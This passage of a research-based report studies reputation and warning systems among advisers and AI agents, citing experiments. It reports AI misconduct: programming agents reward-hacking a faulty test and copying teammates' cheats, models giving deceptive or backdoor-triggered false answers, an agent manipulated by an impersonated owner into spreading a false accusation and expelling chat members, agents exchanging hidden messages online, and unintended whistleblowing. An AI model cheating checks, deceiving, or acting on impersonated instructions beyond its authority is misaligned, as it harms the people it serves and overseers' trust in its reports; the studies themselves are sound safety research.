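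Security software has the same problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a test of tools for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers. An agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections, but to different remote services. A rule based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. The detector that told them apart also checked which service each one used.

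*To trust or not to trust* (2025) reports better results from a simple threshold in teams of language-model agents. The system removed an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries broke the rules. This caught every attacker and removed nobody in runs without attacks. But a threshold this high works only against agents that misbehave almost constantly. An adviser that misleads its clients 60 per cent of the time has less than a 2 per cent chance of crossing it in 20 consultations.

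### When the difference matters

A client that only wants good advice has little need to know an adviser's motives. In the original example, the 1,000 consultations lead to 115 bad outcomes on average: 40 from reliable advisers, 45 from unreliable ones and 30 from deceivers. The unreliable advisers do more harm in total than the deceivers, so the client should avoid both. A Beta reputation, which estimates only how often an adviser gives bad advice, is enough for this.

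Motives matter more when the stakes change. An honest adviser that is wrong about 30 per cent of small orders will probably be wrong about a similar share of large ones. A deceiver with the same record may be waiting to mislead the client on a large order. A client that knows an adviser is honest can keep using it and check its advice.

Motives also matter when a group does more than avoid a bad adviser. A fine may lead a deceiver to give up its commission, but it can't make an honest adviser more knowledgeable, and might even lead that adviser to refuse difficult questions. Permanent exclusion also punishes an adviser for errors it would have stopped making once it had better information.

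The group loses knowledge too. An adviser that is often wrong may be the only one that knows anything about a rare component. Unreliable advisers without such rare knowledge can still be valuable together. Suppose the 15 in the example answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, but a majority vote among them is right 95 per cent of the time, as often as a reliable adviser. Deceivers can coordinate their answers, so a majority vote among them doesn't give the same protection against wrong answers.

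Correcting agents can therefore be better than excluding them. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) tested this in teams of language-model agents after malicious prompts had corrupted some of them. The system compared each agent's internal activity with a normal pattern and pushed the activity back towards that pattern if it differed. Teams completed 97 per cent of their tasks with this method, compared with 83 per cent with methods that isolated the corrupted agents. However, it requires access to each model's internal activity, which competing firms would be unlikely to give one another.

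A group can also judge each piece of advice instead of the adviser. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, assume that agents can't tell faulty agents from hostile ones. In their method, every agent answers a question, rates its neighbours' answers itself, and discards up to a fixed number of those it rates lower than its own. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for several rounds, and no agent leaves the group.

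Lee and colleagues tested groups of four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one attacker. On 500 mathematics problems, the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42–44 per cent to 55–60 per cent, depending on which agents could talk to each other. The strong agents also improved slightly. On common-sense questions, the weak agents hardly changed. Unlike exclusion, this method lets an honest agent benefit from the group while the group ignores its mistakes, but it needs agents that can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and remain wrong. A buyer that could judge recommendations this well would also have less need of an adviser.

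### Evidence of intent

If a group does need to know whether an adviser is deceptive, it can look at the pattern of the errors as well as their number. Each kind of evidence can mislead in both directions:

| Evidence of deception | How a deceiver could avoid showing it | Why an honest adviser might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The errors benefit the adviser | Hide the payments, or add errors that benefit nobody | It sincerely overrates a supplier that happens to pay it |
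| The errors cluster where stakes are high | Make deliberate errors in small matters too | Large orders are often harder to judge |
| The adviser sounds certain of advice it doubts | Express as much doubt as honest advisers do | It has learned to sound confident whatever it thinks |
| The adviser repeats an error after seeing proof | Apologise, then mislead somebody else | It does not believe the complaint |

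#### Gains and stakes

Clients can see who gains from bad advice only if their reports name the supplier it favoured. Suppose there are five suppliers, and honest mistakes favour each equally often. If an adviser makes four honest mistakes, the chance that all four favour the same supplier is only 1 in 125. Four clients who each received one bad recommendation would miss this pattern if they reported only that the advice was bad.

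A deceiver can hide the pattern by spreading its bad recommendations across all five suppliers, but then only one in five earns it a commission. The test therefore reduces the profit from deception even when it fails to expose the deceiver.

The same is true of stakes. Suppose an adviser handles 100 orders, 30 of them large, and wants to mislead its clients about half of the large ones. If it gives bad advice only on those, all 15 of its errors are on large orders. To hide this pattern, it must also give bad advice on half of the 70 small orders. That adds 35 errors and raises its overall error rate to 50 per cent, which a simple count of reports will probably catch. Counting reports and checking them for patterns together limit how often and how selectively a deceiver can lie. A deceiver can still pass both tests if it lies on 30 per cent of orders, regardless of size, and the group tolerates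 unreliable advisers.

#### Stated confidence

It is unclear what should count as intent in a language model. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies methods for vetting employees to AI, argues that a model's misleading answers are no sign of deceitful intent because models lack self-awareness in the human sense. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) avoid the question by defining deception through behaviour. They call an answer deceptive if it systematically misleads in pursuit of some goal other than giving the user truthful information, which excludes ordinary errors.

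Researchers asked models how likely each of their own answers was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). Some tests put the models under pressure to mislead but never asked for a false answer. Another model read the reasoning behind each answer and decided whether the answer was deceptive. For Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was higher than average belief for deceptive answers, and lower or about equal for the rest.

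Low belief was the best warning sign of deception. When Asad and colleagues compared a random deceptive answer with a random non-deceptive one, Qwen's reported belief was lower for the deceptive answer about 87 per cent of the time. For GLM, the figure was 72 or 83 per cent, depending on the test. The non-deceptive answers included both correct answers and honest mistakes, so the results don't show how well the method would separate a deceptive adviser from one that is honestly wrong.

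Clients are more likely to notice commitment, but it is a poor guide. When people chose between two deceptive answers to the same question, they preferred the one with higher commitment 78 per cent of the time. Commitment is also easy to inflate. On one set of questions, an instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its reported belief stayed below 0.1.

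Lee and colleagues show how relying on stated confidence can harm a group. They tested four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol that could solve every problem in a mathematics competition on their own. Three attackers then joined the group and claimed to be completely certain of their wrong answers. With an existing method that relies on stated confidence, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 100 to 10 per cent. When the agents rated the answers themselves, it fell only to 93 per cent.

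Even an agent's report of what it believes can be unreliable. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84 and 87 per cent likely to be correct. Such an adviser may be honest, in that it says what it believes, in which case the deceiver is whoever trained it or supplied its data. Blacklisting the adviser would stop the harm but leave the deceiver free to use another one.

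#### Response to correction

An adviser that admits a mistake when shown proof of it may still repeat it. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on unethical answers to ethical dilemmas, then asked it to identify its own deceptive answers. It recognised at least 95 per cent of them, but when asked to predict which of two answers it would give, it chose the deceptive one 74 per cent of the time in one set of scenarios, up from 31 per cent before the training. A group should therefore judge an adviser's response to correction by its later advice to other clients rather than by its apology.

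### Separate scores for competence and honesty

One number cannot show both how much an adviser knows and whether it tells the truth. Research on trust between people has long treated these separately. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes an influential 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity. *I'm Sorry Dave* argues that the concepts of competence and integrity can also sensibly be applied to AI systems. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) separates beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate.

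Buchegger and Le Boudec score agents separately on two activities, doing the main job and reporting on others. Distinguishing competence from honesty is different, because these are two possible reasons for failing at the same activity.

A group could estimate both by comparing advice that an adviser could profit from with advice that it couldn't. Suppose half of all consultations are of each kind, and two advisers both give bad advice 30 per cent of the time:

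| Adviser | Bad advice when it has nothing to gain | Bad advice when it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest but unreliable | 30% | 30% |
| Deceptive | 5% | 55% |

The middle column measures competence, and the difference between the columns measures honesty. Suppose clients consult each adviser ten times on each kind of question, and the group calls an adviser dishonest if it made at least five more errors where it could gain than where it couldn't. This rule exposes the deceptive adviser 62 per cent of the time and wrongly condemns the unreliable one 1.3 per cent of the time, whereas the group could not tell them apart with a simple count.

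The clients must know when an adviser stands to gain, and a secret commission hides this from them. They could require advisers to disclose their commissions and treat failure to do so as a serious offence in itself. An honest adviser is much less likely to accidentally hide a payment than to accidentally recommend a bad part.

### Punishing the messenger

Honest clients that report bad advice can also look dishonest. In the example with 100 advisers, all 115 reports are true, but 40 concern reliable advisers and 45 concern unreliable ones, so about three-quarters are about advisers that usually give good advice. Most other clients of those advisers will have been satisfied and may conclude that the reporter lied.

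Buchegger and Le Boudec discount such reports but do not punish those who send them. They argue that even a perfect test of an agent's character would not show who is lying, since a report that contradicted the result could still accurately describe what the witness saw.

*What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (Testori and colleagues, 2023) simulated groups that face this choice. In each round, 200 agents met in random pairs and either cooperated or defected. At the start, they cooperated about half of the time. After each meeting, the two agents told each other how two of their recent partners had behaved. In some runs they always told the truth, and in others they always said that those partners had defected, whatever they had done.

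The listeners reacted in one of three ways:

- **Face value:** They believed all gossip and never judged the gossiper.
- **Single reputation:** They guessed the gossiper's motive. If they thought it was honest, they cooperated with the gossiper more in future, and if they thought it was selfish, they cooperated less. They still believed the gossip itself.
- **Double reputation:** Their guess changed only how much weight they gave to that agent's gossip, not how they treated the agent otherwise.

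Testori and colleagues varied how often the listeners guessed correctly. Over 10,000 rounds, cooperation developed as follows:

| Reaction | When all gossip was true | When all gossip was negative |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | Stayed near its starting level | Collapsed |
| Single reputation | Rose to 100% if most guesses were right, collapsed if most were wrong | Collapsed if any guesses were right, settled at about 35% if all were wrong |
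| Double reputation | Stayed near its starting level, however good the guesses | Stayed near its starting level if all guesses were right, collapsed if all were wrong |

When agents had a single reputation, honest gossipers lost their partners' cooperation whenever listeners misread their motives, and if this happened often enough, the whole group stopped cooperating. Separate reputations prevented this damage, because listeners who misjudged a gossiper only ignored some true gossip and relied more on their own experience. Testori and colleagues conclude that agents should ignore gossip they consider selfish but keep cooperating with the gossiper, and should reward the gossiper with more cooperation when they consider the gossip honest.

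Rewarding gossipers, the second half of this advice, is riskier than it looks. It raises cooperation even when the gossipers are lying, which is how groups of undetected slanderers still reached 35 per cent cooperation in the simulation. The simulation measures how much agents cooperate, not how well they avoid cheats, so a group that wants protection from deceivers should not count this result as a success.

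Testori and colleagues also leave open how agents could recognise a motive. Their liars are unusually simple because they never praise anyone, so a listener could identify one by noticing that it only complains. But a client who has had several bad advisers might also have only complaints.

Leaving inaccurate reporters unpunished seems to conflict with Számadó and colleagues' finding that liars multiply if they lose nothing by lying. The conflict is smaller if liars profit only from being believed, because a liar whose reports are ignored can no longer ruin a rival or promote an accomplice. An honest witness ignored by mistake still gets good advice from others. But ignoring a liar does not compensate those it has already harmed, so heavier penalties are easier to justify for reports that are provably invented, such as a complaint about a purchase that never took place.

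### Finding colluders without harming others

Agents that praise each other give the group another kind of evidence, because honest mistakes rarely benefit two agents in turn. In 2022, Marcianò, in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, proposed a method that uses this evidence while leaving honest agents' scores alone. It treats two agents as colluders if three conditions hold:

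1. Each trusts the other highly.
2. Their trust in each other is about equal.
3. The rest of the group places little trust in either.

Marcianò illustrates this with 12 agents, whose trust scores range from 0 to 1. Two pairs of colluders trust their partners at about 0.9. Three honest and popular agents also trust one another, at about 0.4, so they meet the first two conditions. They don't meet the third, because agents outside the trio trust them too. One of the three receives a total of 1.5 from outsiders, while each colluder receives only about 0.02 from everyone except its partner.

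The group then has to correct the scores. One option resembles EigenTrust but treats every agent except the suspects as pre-trusted. This lowers the colluders' reputations, but it also makes the honest agents' reputations almost equal, so the best advisers lose most of their advantage. Marcianò's alternative reduces the trust between suspected colluders almost to zero and leaves the trust that honest agents give unchanged, so good honest agents keep higher reputations than mediocre ones.

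The example shows how the method works but does not test it. Marcianò chose the limits by hand for these 12 agents and leaves experiments for later. Colluders could avoid meeting the first two conditions by praising one another in a circle, so that no two praise each other directly. They could also earn some trust from outsiders by giving them good advice. The method could condemn two honest newcomers that have worked only with each other, because they would meet all three conditions.

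### Suspecting before condemning

Engineers have measured how much a right of reply can help in a simpler setting, a cluster of computers in which each program must keep track of which others are still running. A program that has crashed is hard to distinguish from one that is slow or has lost a few messages, much as a client can't tell a deceiver from an honest adviser that made a mistake.

Das, Gupta and Motivala, in *SWIM*, describe a system in which the programs watch one another and spread the news by gossip. In its full version, it works like this:

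1. A member sends a short message to another and waits for an answer.
2. If none comes, it asks several other members to try, in case the fault lies in its own connection.
3. If they get no answer either, it marks the silent member as a suspect and tells the others. They continue to treat the suspect as a member for the time being.
4. If the suspect learns of the accusation, it can spread an "alive" message that clears it.
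5. If a member receives no such message before a time limit, it declares the suspect dead, and the whole group drops it.

Each accusation and reply carries a number that only the accused can increase. A reply with a higher number cancels the old accusation, even if some members are still passing it on. Warnings about advisers could use the same numbering, so that an adviser who has fixed a fault can cancel earlier complaints about it.

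Das and colleagues tested the system with 17 healthy programs that tried to join a group one after another, while the network lost 10 per cent of all messages. When an accusation led to immediate removal, the group ended up with two members in the basic version and four in a version that spread news by gossip. With the suspicion stage, it ended up with 12, still five short of the full group. The suspicion stage also slowed the removal of members that really had crashed.

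#### When the accuser is at fault

Engineers found a weakness in the suspicion stage during commercial use. *Lifeguard* (2017) reports that healthy programs were still losing their membership because other programs were too slow to process their replies. In a test with 100 machines, overloading four led to hundreds of false alarms, in which healthy machines accepted rumours started by the slow ones and declared other healthy machines dead.

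Lifeguard adds three safeguards to SWIM:

- **Checking oneself:** Each member keeps a count of signs that it may be slow itself, such as missing answers from several others. The higher the count, the longer it waits before accusing anyone.
- **Waiting for independent accusers:** A suspect has a long time to reply at first. This time shrinks as other members report the same suspicion independently.
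- **Telling the accused:** A member that contacts a suspect always mentions the accusation, so the suspect can reply sooner.

In experiments with 128 programs, the engineers repeatedly paused the messages of between 1 and 32 of them. The table shows the total number of false alarms:

| System | All false alarms | False alarms between healthy programs |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| Only telling the accused | 318,935 | 591 |
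| Only waiting for independent accusers | 10,174 | 89 |
| Only checking oneself | 229,574 | 436 |
| All three (Lifeguard) | 5,193 | 25 |

Both kinds of false alarm fell by more than 98 per cent. The median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, though the slowest detections took roughly 2 seconds longer. With stricter time limits, Lifeguard detected failures almost twice as fast as SWIM and produced about two-thirds fewer false alarms between healthy programs. A group that makes careless accusations can therefore sometimes become both faster and fairer. Apple's *Scalable Weakly-consistent Infection-style Process Group Membership Protocol* is a software library that combines SWIM with some of Lifeguard's extensions.

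Clients of advisers could check themselves in a similar way. In the example with 100 advisers, a random consultation goes wrong 11.5 per cent of the time. If a client consults eight different advisers once each and at least six seem to give bad advice, bad luck alone would produce that result only about once in 20,000 times. The client is more likely to be misusing the parts or misunderstanding the advice. It should check for its own mistakes before it reports anyone, and receivers who see so many complaints from one client should consider the same explanation.

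The right of reply is harder to adapt to advisers, who may lie. In SWIM, any reply shows that the accused is running, because a crashed program can't send one. But a deceptive adviser can deny a report as easily as an honest one, so a denial alone is weak evidence. A useful reply would contain evidence that clients can check, such as the test results behind a recommendation or signed reports from other buyers of the same part. An honest adviser won't always have such evidence, and a deceiver may have accomplices who supply it. A reply can at least correct misunderstandings, for instance if the buyer installed the part in the wrong machine.

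Somebody also has to tell the accused about the complaint. This warns a deceiver that it is under suspicion and may expose the reporter to retaliation. A group could pass on the complaint without the reporter's name, although the accused may guess who complained from the details.

### Redemption

Some honest advisers will lose their reputations despite these precautions, and others will deserve a bad reputation at first but improve later. Buchegger and Le Boudec give agents two ways to recover their reputations. Each agent keeps its own opinions and regularly reclassifies the others, so an agent that some have excluded can usually prove itself to the rest. If everyone has excluded it, the fading of old evidence is supposed to help.

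Fading doesn't clear a bad reputation by itself, however. Suppose a client's counts for an adviser are 12 for bad advice and 4 for good, which gives an estimated rate of bad advice of 0.75. If the client observes nothing and both counts fade by 1 per cent in each period, they fall to 1.2 and 0.4 after about 230 periods, but the estimate is still 0.75. New evidence can now change the estimate more easily. At first, the adviser would have needed nine good results in a row to bring it below 0.5, but now it needs only one, though someone still has to consult the adviser for that to happen.

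A group could offer the chance deliberately. Suppose it blacklists advisers after five reports, as in the example, and then consults each one ten more times on minor matters. It readmits those that give bad advice fewer than five times. On average, 1.9 of the 2.3 honest advisers return, along with 0.7 of the 4.2 deceivers. The trial causes about 32 more bad outcomes, so it makes sense only if the stakes are much lower than usual.

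These figures hold only if deceivers behave as badly during the trial as before it. Deceivers that know they are on trial will give good advice until the group readmits them, so nearly all will return. Unannounced checks, like those Abedini and colleagues used, would make it harder for deceivers to fake good behaviour. The group can also restrict readmitted advisers to small orders for a while, much as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they establish a reputation. An honest adviser loses some income under this restriction, but much less than it would lose through permanent exclusion.

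## Warnings among AI agents at work

RepuNet and ALIGN showed that gossip can change how language-model agents behave in simple games. An agent at work has a task to finish, and heeding a warning may mean failing it. Vaid (2026) put programming agents in this position in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

### A faulty test and a teammate's cheat

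Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In Vaid's experiments, each agent had to write a program that passed several tests, but one test checked for a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for them. An agent that couldn't complete the task had to stop and explain why. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or reported the faulty test, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer for that test.

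Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because of the faulty test, it labelled code that cheated successfully "accepted" and correct programs "rejected". A reputation system based on these labels would have ranked the cheating agents above the honest ones.

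Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added warnings to the team chat. Each appeared to come from an honest teammate and named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. The table shows the results of three experiments:

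| What the record showed | Messages in the chat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| A cheat without a label | None | 54 of 84 |
| A cheat without a label | The cheater recommends its method | 53 of 84 |
| A cheat without a label | One honest warning | 18 of 84 |
| Six teammates, one of them a cheater, no labels | None | 61 of 80 |
| Six teammates, one of them a cheater, no labels | One honest warning | 12 of 80 |
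| Six teammates, one of them a cheater, no labels | Two honest warnings | 2 of 80 |
| A cheat without a label | One honest warning | 20% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | The same warning | 82% |

When the cheat had no label, one warning prevented most of the cheating and a second prevented nearly all the rest. A team that ignored warnings until several witnesses agreed would have lost most of this benefit. But these agents needed such a rule less than clients who hear a complaint about an adviser, because they could open the test file and check the warning themselves. Their instructions also already prohibited cheating, so the warning probably worked more as a reminder than as new evidence.

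### Warnings that come too late

The same warning had much less effect once the record marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid's main explanation is that agents took this label as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. The acceptance rule had a similar effect by itself. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no other agent do it.

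An honest agent left a warning in the record above its own code, but it hardly reduced cheating. With the warning, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it. The cheat in that record was already labelled "accepted", and the label may have mattered more than where the warning appeared.

Correcting the record itself worked better, but not well. In one experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent that cheated. In another, a note in the record that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent with GPT-5.6-luna.

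Agents also copied cheats that they knew had been rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that the record gave agents a working method as well as permission, since every correct solution failed the test. When a group attaches evidence to its warnings, agents that would not have thought of a cheat may learn it from a complaint that shows exactly how it was done.

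Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before any code is accepted. Honest agents should also have a way to get an acceptance reversed.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

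### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also tested warnings in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

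Cheating spread mainly between neighbours. Forty-four per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings therefore matter most near the first cheater, before its neighbours' neighbours have seen the method.

These figures come from a single programming problem. On the second problem Vaid tried, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so warnings had nothing to prevent. The effect could be much larger or smaller on other tasks.

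### Naming the trick instead of the culprit

None of the chat warnings named the teammate that had cheated. Vaid's experiments therefore test whether agents act on shared warnings, but reveal little about reputation. They don't show whether agents would believe an accusation against a teammate, stop working with that teammate, or trust it again later.

Unlike an accusation, a warning that names only the trick can't ruin an innocent agent's reputation, and it remains useful if the cheater returns under a new name. The five purchasing programs could warn one another that a certain supplier's parts fail within a week, without mentioning the adviser that recommended them. But the adviser would keep its clients and could recommend another bad supplier.

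Warnings about tricks can also be false. A liar could claim that a correct test is faulty or that an honest supplier's parts are defective. All of Vaid's warnings were true, so it is unclear how many agents would have checked a false one before acting on it.

### A shared warning and an invented accusation

Vaid planted the warnings, so the experiments do not show whether agents would warn one another without instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent did so. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and long-term memory and could talk to people and other agents on a chat server.

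A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to answer their emails, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the researcher was "running the same pattern on both of us". The researcher had started with an ordinary conversation about research, then asked for lists of files, and then asked the agents to move some. Mira agreed that it had become careless and promised to refuse such requests from her in future.

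This gossip was especially useful because Doug reported its own experience and Mira could compare the report with its own messages. Mira also responded proportionately, planning to refuse only one kind of request and asking the owner for guidance. Shapira and colleagues describe this as agents updating their behaviour, but an agent's promise is weak evidence of what it will do. Another agent in the same study announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied again each time somebody wrote to it.

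The case prompted the researchers to test whether agents would spread a false accusation just as readily. One of them impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, invented an emergency in which a named person was threatening serious harm, and told Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed all its contacts and tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed because Ash's account had been suspended for an unrelated reason, but within minutes several people were asking about the email.

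In both cases, an agent passed on a warning about somebody who was absent. Doug acted unprompted and from experience, while Ash followed an instruction and relied entirely on the word of a supposed owner. Weighing a report by its source does not help an agent that misidentifies the source, as Ash did. It had earlier noticed when a researcher took the owner's name in a channel they had already used, because the account number had not changed. But it accepted the same false name in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier attempt.

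Ash also punished people because of false accusations. A researcher persuaded it to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher then added a list of banned members with their alleged offences, such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the chat server, including members of the research team, so one person with access to the list could have anyone excluded.

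These are single cases, and the agents ran on different models. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Ash on Kimi K2.5. Agents also refused some similar requests. One declined to publish a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents, although the researcher tried many variations.

Agreement between agents can mislead even when the agents are careful. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both rejected it and asked the owner's chat account for confirmation, which an impostor controlling that account would also have given. They then treated each other's agreement as further support, and one of them praised the "good redundancy". Their conclusion was correct, but a rule requiring two independent witnesses would have wrongly counted them as two, since both relied on the same account.

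### Honest agents that carry false claims

Ash spread a lie that somebody else had invented. False claims can also spread when nobody is trying to deceive anyone, for instance after an agent misreads a web page. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied what well-meaning agents do with such claims. Three agents running on the same model debated questions about common sense, morality or facts. Some of the agents first read a short passage with a false claim that pointed to a wrong answer, with no warning that the passage might be unreliable.

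An agent working alone lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy after reading such a passage, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. Rewriting the claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference to the harm it did.

The researchers compared each debate with a simpler method, in which three agents answered separately and the majority decided. The same number of agents read the false passage in both versions:

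- **One misinformed agent:** Debate was never significantly better than separate answers. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents voted at the end, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of losing the vote.
- **Two or three misinformed agents:** Debate was up to 24 points better, though not for every model and question type. Even so, a group in which all three had read the false passage remained 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

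The misinformed agent had more influence than an uninformed agent because it disagreed with others more often and sometimes spoke last. In disagreements, others adopted its answer no more often than they adopted an uninformed agent's. They adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

These results suggest that a group should collect opinions about an adviser separately before its members discuss them. With one misinformed member in three, separate answers did at least as well as discussion, and a debate used roughly ten times as much text as three separate answers. Jurca and Faltings's payments for honest reports also require collecting opinions separately, but for a different reason.

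Checks on honesty offer little protection here, because an agent that passes on a false claim believes it and may have a long record of accurate reports. Becker and colleagues had more success with a one-sentence warning to the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage and voted at the end, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points. It caused no significant loss when the passage was true. With only one misinformed agent, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some tests and made no clear difference in others.

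A separate verifier never improved accuracy. It listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the agents had stated their answers. This resembles Vaid's result that a warning has much less effect after a cheat has been accepted into the record, although the causes may differ.

These effects may differ in size for gossip about advisers. The debates used the passages most likely to mislead, and the three open-weight models are well behind the best current ones. On the other hand, an agent can often use what it already knows to reject a false claim about common sense, but it usually has no such knowledge about a stranger accused of fraud.

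### Hotlines to people

An agent that suspects another of misconduct can also tell a person who may be able to investigate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed incident reporting that both people and AI agents could use. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported that, after a series of incidents, two new hotlines were inviting agents to report other agents' suspected misbehaviour.

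Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists a hotline for AIs on a public profile and asks that only AIs use it. The profile also gives encryption keys that let an agent send a message only Greenblatt can read. The same keys appear on the hotline's site and on Greenblatt's GitHub page, so an agent can compare them to check that nobody has put up a false key. The keys identify the receiver but do not prove that a message comes from an AI or that its contents are true.

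Outside investigators may also struggle to find out who is responsible for an agent. Shortly before the hotlines made the news, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described websites, including a German wiki, that AI agents had used to exchange messages. Volunteers could read the messages, but on most of the newly found sites they could not tell which company ran the agents. Hotline operators could therefore receive an accurate report and have nobody to contact.

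Reporting to an investigator differs from gossip among peers in several ways:

| | Gossip among peers | Report to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Others can avoid the accused at once | Nothing changes until somebody has checked the report |
| Evidence | Listeners mostly rely on their own experience | An investigator inside the company may be able to inspect records and question the people involved |
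| Strongest response | The group stops dealing with the accused | The operator corrects the agent or shuts it down |
| False accusation | The accused may lose all its partners | The accused loses nothing if the investigator finds the mistake |
| Main weakness | Repetition can pass for independent evidence | Too many reports, or an investigator with something to hide |

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give the AI systems they use internally a way to report misconduct, and train them to use it. For example, an agent might discover that its own user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and turned off the security alerts. Reporting this to the user would only warn the culprit. According to the essay, such channels will probably be most useful at first against misconduct by people, because a company can usually inspect and correct a misbehaving AI directly.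 That could change if AI systems learn to resist correction.

An agent should investigate before it reports anyone. In another of the essay's examples, an agent notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it files no report. If it had reported the change immediately, it would have accused an innocent colleague.

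Without such checks, even fairly accurate agents could overwhelm the investigators. Suppose agents observe 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which involve misconduct. If they report 90 per cent of the misconduct and 1 per cent of the innocent actions, the investigators receive 9 true reports and about 100 false ones. If each report takes an hour to check, that is a full day's work for 14 people. If the agents gossiped instead, about 100 innocent agents or people could come under suspicion every day, and nobody would have the job of clearing them.

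The essay also warns that people could use the channels to harm colleagues or could mislead investigators with fabricated evidence. Ash's case suggests that an impostor could get an honest agent to file a false complaint, which would then come from an agent with a good record and no motive to lie.

The essay suggests that agents record evidence where investigators and monitoring systems can see it but the suspected user can't, so that a culprit gets no warning. It acknowledges that agents could use such a space for scheming, so the space should remain open to monitoring. An investigator can still hear the accused's side before acting, whereas an agent that loses its partners through gossip may never learn why.

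Developers may not want their models to report people on their own initiative. The essay quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company says the whistleblowing it observed was unintended. An agent that contacts an outside hotline could also reveal confidential information, even if its suspicion is correct.

A group could combine both kinds of report by warning its members about the trick immediately and sending the suspect's name and the evidence only to an investigator. The five purchasing programs would then stop buying the faulty parts without condemning the adviser on one client's word. Until the investigator reached a conclusion, though, they would have to check everything else that adviser recommended.
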